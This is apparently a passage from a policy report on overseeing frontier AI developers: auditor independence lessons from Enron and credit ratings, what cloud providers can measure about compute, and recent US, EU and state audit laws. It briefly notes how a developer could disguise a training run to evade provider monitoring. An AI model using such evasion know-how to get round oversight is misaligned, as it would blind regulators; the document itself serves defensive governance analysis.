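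The number of reported violations alone does not show how many there were. An audit team that returns to a factory may report fewer because it has become friendly with the managers or because the factory fixed the earlier problems. Suppliers that volunteer to pay for audits may have fewer violations, and buyers may send their best auditors to the factories they trust least. Only repeat inspections like those in Gujarat could distinguish between these explanations.

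The finding about returning teams is still relevant to embedded AI assessments, in which familiarity is part of the design. A developer or regulator could keep some of the benefit of experience while bringing in a few new people for each assessment.

*Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) identifies several conditions under which codes and monitoring are more likely to coincide with real improvements in suppliers' labour standards.

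### Company accounts after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. At the time, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another's work.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their own auditors but gave the power to hire and dismiss them to a committee of independent directors. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner to step aside after five years. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can fine audit firms or bar them from the business. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and most others at least every three years. Public companies and brokers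 fund it through a compulsory fee.

The board's inspectors judged that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. These rates do not describe audits in general, because the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier ones. A poorly supported opinion can also still be correct. Changes from one year to the next may also reflect a different choice of audits or stricter or milder inspectors.

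It is hard to isolate the board's effect by comparing audits before and after 2002, because the other reforms arrived at the same time and Enron's collapse had already alarmed auditors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, because some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a company might not survive and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients' profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. The countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways that affect accounting, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful.

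The SEC appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, can remove them and approves the board's budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work into the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. That July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman. An inspectorate for AI auditors would be open to the same kind of pressure, probably from companies with more political influence than accounting firms have.

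### Where client-pays checks work tolerably

In most of these records, checkers were more lenient when they had more to gain from the client. The size of the effect varies widely. Many auditors in the Gujarat experiment filed false readings, whereas one more competitor in New York changed the result for only about one failing car in a hundred. Even where Becker and Milbourn found credit ratings at their worst, the ratings distinguished risky companies from safe ones.

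Competition does not always make checkers more lenient. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which S&P's arrival as a second agency made insurance companies' ratings more informative, and evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts. The institutional investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and find out within months whether they were right. But a corporate bond may not mature for ten or twenty years after its first rating. AI auditing is more like bond rating than stock forecasting in this respect.

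A measurable standard helped in New York because it left mechanics less room to tamper with the result. Repeat inspection gives financial auditors a reason to gather evidence they could otherwise skip. Corporate issuers cannot suppress a bad rating by refusing to pay for it. Moody's and S&P can rate a bond without the issuer's help because public companies must publish detailed accounts. AI regulators could similarly let qualified outsiders publish assessments that a developer has not commissioned, but those outsiders would need some access of their own.

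Liability differs from inspection because injured investors can sue an auditor even if no inspector has looked at its work. The record of liability is harder to interpret. Andersen stopped auditing public companies within a year of Enron's collapse, which shows that exposure to liability can ruin a large firm, but the possibility of ruin did not prevent the failure.

These statistics cannot show which safeguard helps most, because rules on hiring, inspection and penalties usually take effect together. They also require large samples. Bennett and colleagues needed millions of tests to detect an effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point, and Becker and Milbourn could check ratings against hundreds of later defaults. There are only a handful of frontier developers and few publicly confirmed failures, so a regulator could not detect lenient AI auditors this way and would have to rely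 on repeat assessments.

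## What compute providers can see and stop

It is easier to check how much computing power a developer has bought than whether its model is safe, because cloud companies have to measure computing power to bill for it. Heim and colleagues based much of their 2024 proposal for compute providers on these billing records. Providers could probably have done much of what the proposal asks with the tools they had then. US law has since changed direction and still requires very little of what was proposed.

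### Four jobs for a provider

Securing means keeping thieves and saboteurs away from customers' models. A provider guards the building, updates the hardware's built-in software and runs the firewalls. It can, for example, help stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Heim and colleagues think the usual measures are enough against opportunistic attackers if the customer is careful too, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers.

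A provider can also create security risks itself. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports that Microsoft used engineers in China for nearly a decade to service the US Defense Department's computer systems. American supervisors were supposed to watch them but often lacked the skill to do so. The security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers, though the company maintains that it had disclosed the programme to the department. Congress has since banned the practice. A government that relies on cloud companies to protect AI models would need to check their security practices for itself.

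Record keeping means storing information that the provider mostly collects anyway, such as how many chips each customer rented and for how long. If an AI system later caused serious harm, investigators could use these records to trace who had trained or run it. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a separate duty. A provider could keep most records to itself unless it received a warrant, but report the largest training runs to the government as they happen.

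Verifying a customer's claims takes more work. Suppose a customer rents enough chips to train one very large model but says it is training several small ones. The provider can compare this claim with how the chips are communicating and ask for evidence if the two don't match, much as a bank asks about a suspicious transfer.

Compute providers can enforce rules by restricting access. A provider could refuse to start a run above a legal threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or slow a job down while regulators investigate. Providers control the machines, so they can already close any customer's account or stop a single job. But in 2024 they could not tell which model a job was running without looking at the customer's code or data. An order to switch off one dangerous model would therefore be hard to carry out without the developer's help. The provider might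 have to close the whole account, which would also shut down every lawful product running on it.

### What the records reveal

Heim and colleagues based their account of what providers know on published privacy policies and on conversations with large and small providers.

| What the provider could record | What it helps to establish | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
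|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Identity | Yes | Often |
| Chips rented and hours of use | Type of work, amount of compute | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Type of work, amount of compute | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Activity of individual chips and their memory | The same, more precisely | Some do | Partly, but the job runs less efficiently |
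| Code, training data and settings | What the model learned from, which tests the developer ran | No | Not applicable |

Identity records are the easiest to falsify. A customer can give a false name or, as the shell-company experiments suggest, use a real company whose owner nobody has checked. Heim and colleagues recommend borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately controls the customer. This would be too expensive to do for every customer, but providers could reserve it for the few who can afford enough chips to train a frontier model.

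Billing records are much harder to falsify, because a customer can only use chips that the provider has assigned to it.

### Counting the compute

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used. A basic estimate needs the bill and one assumption:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Engineers measure the speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Take 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, running at 40 per cent utilisation:

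20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

That comes to about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day. At this rate, a training run passes the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act after about 14.5 days. It takes about 145 days to pass 10^26, the threshold in a US executive order that is no longer in force.

The bill does not show utilisation, which heavily affects how long a run takes to reach a threshold. At 20 per cent, the run would need 29 days to reach the European threshold. The provider can still calculate a firm upper limit on the compute used by assuming that the chips ran at full speed throughout, which no real training run achieves. At full speed, these chips would need about 58 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26. If the customer returns them after 50 days, the provider knows that nothing the customer ran on them passed that threshold. But the customer could have passed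 the European one, which takes less than six days at full speed.

Providers can narrow the estimate by measuring what the hardware does. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they have run, though reading the counters may require the manufacturer's software. Power use is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

Even an exact total gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. In 145 days, the customer could have trained one model with 10^26 FLOP or ten with 10^25 each, or it could have spent the whole time answering users' questions. A provider also sees only the part of a customer's compute that it supplies. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, because a very fast rate can reveal a training run that continues elsewhere.

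### Telling training from other work

To find out what the computing was for, a provider has to classify the workload, the job the chips are running. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) adds that a finished model needs a constant internet connection to serve its users, whereas a model in training usually reads data stored nearby.

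Computer scientists have trained software to recognize such patterns. The software identified which of ten kinds of AI model a job involved, with 95 per cent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs in a dataset from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small number of hardware set-ups, so identifying models in a commercial data centre would probably be harder.

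A classifier with a 5 per cent error rate could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider uses it to check 1,000 jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs, and it errs equally often on both kinds of job. It would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 50, so roughly five alarms in six would be false. Reporting every alarm would waste the regulator's time and might cast suspicion on innocent customers. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest first setting aside every customer without enough hardware to train a frontier model. The provider would then ask the few remaining customers what they are doing, use the classifier to check their answers, and investigate unclear cases before reporting anyone.

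A customer could try to disguise a training run, for example by leaving some of its chips' capacity unused. On a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, the wasted computing power may discourage many kinds of disguise, but a developer that stood to earn billions from an unreported model might accept the waste.

Honest customers' workloads will change too, as Heim and colleagues warned. Developers now also train models by letting them attempt tasks, sometimes with tools and internet access, and rewarding success. These training runs spend much of their time producing answers, as a finished model does when it serves users, so the signs that worked in 2024 are probably less reliable for them.

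### What confidential computing might add

Confidential computing might let a developer prove facts about its data or tests without handing over its files. Many modern processors, including Nvidia's H100 AI chip, have a mode called a trusted execution environment, which hides code and data even from the company that owns the machine. The processor can also sign a statement about what ran in this mode. A developer could run an agreed safety test on a model in this mode, then send the regulator only the result and the signed statement that the test was run on that model.

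As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. Proving facts about training was further off than proving that a test had taken place. One published method for verifying training data still required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier.

Even with a perfect proof, an auditor would still have to judge whether the test was good and confirm that the public was using the same model.

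Cloud companies currently sell the technology for a different purpose, to assure customers that the provider cannot see their data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law-journal article, describes services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google that hide a customer's data from the provider even while the provider's machines are processing it. Customers can also encrypt stored data with keys that only they hold. If a customer used these protections and offered no proof in return, the provider would have to rely on billing records, power use and network traffic.

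### The American rules

In January 2021, Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer rules for American cloud services with foreign customers, because foreign hackers were using those services. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the idea to AI. Cloud companies were to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Domestic developers were to report their large training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests.

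The order also required owners of computing clusters to declare the location and computing power of any cluster that had fast connections between its machines and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example have a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^19, a fifth of that, so their owner would not have had to declare them, even though they could pass the order's training threshold in five months.

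The order did not give cloud companies the job of checking the domestic developers' reports, though they could have confirmed the amount of computation.

The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024 to carry out both presidents' orders. Providers would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they rented. For each reportable training run, providers would also have had to supply the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. The draft covered large models whose capabilities could help with malicious cyber activity. It did not say how anyone would determine those capabilities, as Lu points out, and a provider cannot determine them from billing records.

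The government could also have made a provider cut off a foreign customer or a whole jurisdiction, but only after a pattern of malicious cyber activity through American cloud services. It could not have stopped a training run just because the finished model might be dangerous.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but not his own 2021 order. More than a year later, the draft rule was still not binding. Cloud providers have no binding obligation to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

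Congress has meanwhile focused on China. American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but they generally do not stop those companies from renting the same chips over the internet, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* notes that cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. Senator McCormick's office (2025) complains that the Commerce Department's export bureau "has no authority to require a license" for such rentals.

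The Remote Access Security Act would give it that authority. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the controls would depend on a finding that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, not including the Remote Access Security Act, to the annual defence bill.

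A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, some chip shipments now need a licence if they go to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has. Operators abroad will therefore have to find out where their largest customers are based. But these rules depend on the customer's nationality, and they don't require an American provider to report that an American developer has begun a very large training run.

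### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. Three or four models, including GPT-4, had passed that threshold by March 2024, according to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield. The Act does not require the cloud company to confirm the number of operations.

Operators of European data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment had to file figures for 2023 on their energy consumption, incoming and outgoing data traffic, and the amount of data they stored and processed. A duty to report very large AI customers would be more commercially sensitive, but the operators would already be used to filing reports.

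### What providers have done so far

Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud service, although American export controls barred their sale to Chinese buyers. According to Issues in Science and Technology, this became public only because Reuters journalists searched through Chinese procurement documents.

Renting out the chips was generally legal, so the case does not show that Amazon broke the law. It also provides little evidence of what Amazon could see. The company may have known exactly who its customer was, but it had no general duty to tell the government, and better monitoring technology would not have changed that.

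Cloud companies sometimes cut customers off, though the best-known cases did not involve training frontier models. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol. It said Parler had breached its terms of service by failing to remove posts encouraging violence. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The *Guardian* had reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

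In both cases the company enforced its own terms after a public outcry, without an order from a regulator. Amazon could read Parler's posts because they were public. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records without opening the customer's files. It said these records, including some on the use of storage and AI services, supported parts of the newspaper's account. This fits Heim and colleagues' view that a provider can learn a good deal from ordinary records. But Microsoft already had those records when the newspaper published its story, and it began the review that led it to act only after publication.

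Neither customer was a frontier developer that paid the provider billions of dollars or that the provider partly owned, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a provider would stop a training run by one of its most valuable customers.

### Privacy and the Constitution

Cloud customers hand over valuable data partly because the provider promises not to look at it. Lu examines how far the government could override such promises under American law. Her answer depends mostly on the kind of information a rule requires.

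The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally apply to a private company, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can count as the government's agent. American law requires online platforms to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but does not require them to look for such images. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it automatically compared customers' files with known images, because no statute required it to. A law that ordered cloud companies to search customers' training data would be much harder to defend on that ground.

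Business records have less protection. The Supreme Court has held that people cannot expect privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because the telephone company records them for its own purposes. Lu expects courts to treat records of compute use similarly. She thinks encrypted files are different because the customer has deliberately locked them, but courts have not settled this. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption alone cannot create a right to privacy. Courts also disagree on whether customers give up their protection by accepting a provider's terms of service.

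Providers could raise their own objections under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts often let the government require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if doing so is not too burdensome. A report that a customer used a certain number of chips for a month would very probably qualify. But whether a customer's model could help hackers is a matter of judgement, so the Commerce Department's draft rule was harder to defend on that point.

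Lu goes further and argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably violate the First Amendment. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never fully resolved the question. Lu's argument depends on the software counting as speech, and some commentators reply that code that only performs a function does not.

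These legal limits largely match the technical ones. Providers can already tell who rented how many chips and for how long, and Lu expects a duty to report such facts to survive in court. The contents of a training run are hard for providers to see and legally risky for the government to demand. Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measurements, but concedes that regulators would then learn less about what they most want to know.

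The amount of compute used to train a model can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield mention AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A dangerous biological model trained with that much compute would be far below either threshold.

Supporters of identity checks reply that the checks reveal who a customer is to the government, but not the customer's data. Issues in Science and Technology compares them with the checks banks do. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because banks also monitor what customers do with their money and report suspicious activity. Heim and colleagues offer a better answer, which is to check only customers who rent enough computing power to train or run frontier models. Most of these customers are large companies, whereas laws such as the EU's data protection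 regulation mainly protect individuals. The Commerce Department's draft instead covered every foreign customer.

Foreign companies may still be reluctant to let an American provider report on them to Washington. European judges have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States for not protecting Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which might then share some of the information.

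### Developers that own their data centres

A cloud company's records are useful evidence because someone other than the developer keeps them. Google, however, trains models in its own data centres. It has the same information about chips, power and traffic as any cloud company, but a regulator that asks for it is again relying on a developer's report about itself. The power to refuse service is also of little use, because Google would have to refuse service to itself.

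A similar problem arises when the provider is a separate company but owns part of the developer or works closely with it. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships, because both companies profit from rapid progress. They suggest more outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection, rules that keep the two companies sufficiently independent, and possibly competition law to limit the closest partnerships.

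A government could get some independent evidence from a chip registry, a record of who has bought the most advanced AI chips and where they have gone. The regulator could then repeat the earlier calculation without billing records. If the registry showed that a developer owned 20,000 of these chips, the regulator would know that a run on them would take at least about 58 days to pass 10^26 operations. It would not know whether the developer was training a model or serving customers, so inspectors would still have to visit and compare the developer's logs with its power use.

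A registry also depends on accurate reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large customer of Nvidia, helped supply restricted chips to China. Heim and colleagues want spot checks on compute providers for this reason, and suggest that governments might license them, as they do operators of other critical infrastructure. A provider or self-supplying developer that broke the rules could then lose its licence or its access to new chips. Losing access to new chips would not stop a training run on the chips it already had, so the government would also need the power to order a shutdown.

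Chips might eventually take over part of the cloud company's role. Lu describes proposals for built-in mechanisms that would measure how much computation a chip had done and where, without revealing the data. A developer with its own data centre could send these readings straight to the regulator. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody had tampered with the mechanisms and that the data centre contained no chips without them.

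## How AI laws choose, pay and supervise auditors

Lawmakers have turned to auditors to check developers' safety claims, which the American rules on cloud computing do not require anyone to do. In 2026 Illinois made audits compulsory for the largest developers, California created a registry and an official designation for auditors but did not require developers to hire them, and two members of Congress proposed federal licences. A law can require an audit and still leave the auditor dependent on the developer, so the audit's value rests heavily on who picks the auditor, what the auditor has to judge and who reads the result.

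### What the auditor has to judge

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, an outside party must examine annually whether each of the largest AI developers followed its own safety plan. James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, call this the first time an American government has required someone other than the AI company to check its safety claims. They founded an AI assurance company, so laws like this one would probably bring them business.

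A company can pass this kind of audit by following a weak plan, and the audit gives it a reason to promise less. An auditor can easily catch a company breaking a promise to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, but hardly ever can if the company promised to test only "where appropriate".

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require more of the biggest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

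According to Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter that has expressed concern about the bill's effect on small companies, the bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit of their compliance with it. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether following the framework as written would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, including when the company uses a model only internally.

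Whether a plan is good enough matters more than whether the developer followed it, but is harder to check. Two competent verifiers with the same records should agree on whether a developer ran a promised test. They may honestly disagree on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a developer could then look for the more lenient verifier. It would also be harder to show afterwards that a lenient verifier had been dishonest rather than mistaken.

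The bill is not yet law. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, was still calling for a committee vote in September. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster in the new Congress. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be pretty hard.

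Under the enacted text of California's Senate Bill 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant for IVO status proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The state's Government Operations Agency judges them by criteria it has not yet written. The companion law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, but there are few for frontier safety.

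The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognized way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models for large-scale risks. They may skip this testing if a model is no riskier than a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The code covers more kinds of risk than the American state laws. Brundage and colleagues find that it fully includes misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems and information security, while the developer laws of California and New York only partly include misuse and unintended behaviour.

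Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that dismissed a troublesome auditor would face no penalty under it.

| | Who needs an audit | What the auditor judges | Who picks and pays | Barred ties | Who licenses the auditor |
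|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, current law | Nobody | Controls needed for state law; for IVOs, a system's risks | Developer | Interests likely to impair independence; for IVOs, fees that depend on the result | State agency registers auditors and designates IVOs |
| California, November 2026 proposals | Major developers of advanced models | Compliance with state standards | Developer pays; state might assign | Loss of licence for too little independence | State |
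| Illinois, from 2028 | Largest developers, every year | Whether the company followed its own plan | Developer | Shared financial interest | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large developers every year; very large ones continuously | Whether the company followed its framework; for very large ones, also whether the framework is adequate | Very large developers retain their own IVO | Conflict-of-interest rules for assessors | Commerce Department, for IVOs |
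| EU code (voluntary) | Signatories with the most capable models | The model's large-scale risks | Developer | Evaluator must be independent | Nobody |

### Ties to the developer

Assembly Bill 1405 has the most detailed rules on independence. An auditor may not take the job if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the developer in whatever the audit covers. People working on the audit may not look for a job with the developer during that time.

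Under the final law, an audit firm's employees may take a job with the developer as soon as they finish auditing it. An earlier version of the bill made them wait 12 months, but the legislature dropped that clause. The threat of losing its registration may keep an audit firm honest, but it does little to deter an employee who is about to leave for the developer. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period in both directions, but the law requires one only for people who move from the developer to the audit firm.

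AB 1405 also has no general ban on auditors selling other services to the developers they audit. After Enron, Congress banned financial auditors from selling specific services to the companies they audit. Under AB 1405, an auditor could argue that a consulting contract on an unrelated subject would not affect its judgement.

Illinois forbids a developer to retain an auditor with which it shares a financial interest. The Malackowskis think this excludes many specialist evaluators, because those evaluators have research relationships with developers. Their reading may be too broad, since an unpaid research project is not obviously a financial interest. Ordinary audit fees presumably do not count, or no auditor could charge for its work.

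Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Californian legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, testified at a state Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. A ban on shares, side contracts or success fees does not relieve this pressure if the developer can still decide which evaluators get access.

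### Discipline, reports and bad findings

Illinois has no licence, registry or board for AI auditors. An accounting firm that did a poor audit could still face discipline from its profession's regulator, but a specialist evaluator has no such regulator.

In California, anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may then investigate. It can remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general, but only after giving the auditor a chance to contest the charge or correct the problem. The law does not provide for routine inspections or repeat audits. It protects audit firm employees who report violations, and they are the people most likely to know if the firm left something out. Auditors must keep the evidence for their conclusions for ten years, which would help an investigator prove years later that a report was false. Licensed accountants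 can follow their profession's independence rules instead of those in AB 1405, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the developer. The report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and any gaps in the auditor's access. This information would be valuable to a regulator, but neither of California's laws requires the auditor or the developer to send the report to the state or publish it. IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and on changes to their governance and funding, but they don't have to say what they found at any developer.

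An audit report may still be disclosed in court. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit of that system to a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's note on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the phrase's exact meaning is unclear. The clause applies whatever the audit found, so a damning report might hurt the developer's defence.

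Under an earlier version of SB 813, if an approved private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the bill's history on CalMatters. A certificate could have saved a developer a great deal of money, which would have given it more reason to reward a certifier for being lenient. The enacted law offers developers far less, so they have less reason to get an audit or to corrupt one.

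The federal bill's backers describe stronger consequences. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a June commentary on the draft bill in the Washington Examiner, says that IVOs would report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. If an IVO found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The threat of a court order matters a good deal because, in Gujarat, accurate pollution audits made a difference mainly at plants that had reason to fear the regulator. But an attorney general would have to be willing to sue one of the country's most valuable companies, and a judge would have to weigh technical evidence that the company's experts would dispute.

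### California's proposals for a stricter system

California may soon replace much of its voluntary system. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed nine days after the two laws, brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for the registry from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in January 2029, so registration will be open but optional for about 13 months. Newsom also asked for advice on whether IVOs should work inside developers' offices and verify the safety documents that developers must file.

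The Government Operations Agency published its answer in November, after consulting four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the answer recommends that the state rather than the companies set baseline standards, and that independent testing be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. IVOs would also need sufficient access to the models and would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency.

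CalMatters also reports a recommendation that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations instead of letting developers hire their own. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts, has proposed regulatory markets that rely on developers choosing among licensed private regulators, a choice that assignment would remove.

The report also recommends letting officials order an immediate shutdown, but only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The developer could challenge the order in court. Most bad audit findings would fall well short of that standard. A shutdown would be out of proportion if, for example, an IVO discovered that a developer had skipped a promised test, so legislators would also need to provide fines or other smaller penalties.

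None of this is binding unless the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose a system more demanding than any of these laws. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and work on standardized terms, so that a developer could not shop around for easier ones. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming that the developer's were acceptable. A developer could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms, would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could withdraw their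 accreditation.

Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can speak to | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company says | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Possible now; the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less of the company's word | Risks across the company | Deeper access; the near-term goal for the leading developers |
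| 3 | Fewer untested assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Research and trial audits |
| 4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive | Whether the company has deceived the auditor in any important way | More research, after trials at level 3 |

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes the fourth level as strong enough to support treaties between countries. Brundage, who founded the institute, has an obvious interest in more and deeper audits, but the levels are still useful because they make an auditor state how much it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits.

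An accurate audit at that level can still mislead. The auditor may find a company's public chatbot well controlled while employees use an internal version with far wider permissions. The company may relax a filter a week after the audit, or protect its public product but leave its training systems open to thieves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including how it divides its computing power between projects. If the company cannot account for some of that computing power, it may not fully understand its own activities, or it may be hiding something. A cloud provider's bill would be especially useful because the developer did not write it. A regulator with both the bill and the audit report could ask the auditor about a month of heavy computing missing from the report.

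They add that an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks and should lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. An annual audit like Illinois's would leave long gaps between checks on a company that updates its models all the time. The FRONTIER Act's continuous assessment would fit better, though only for very large developers.

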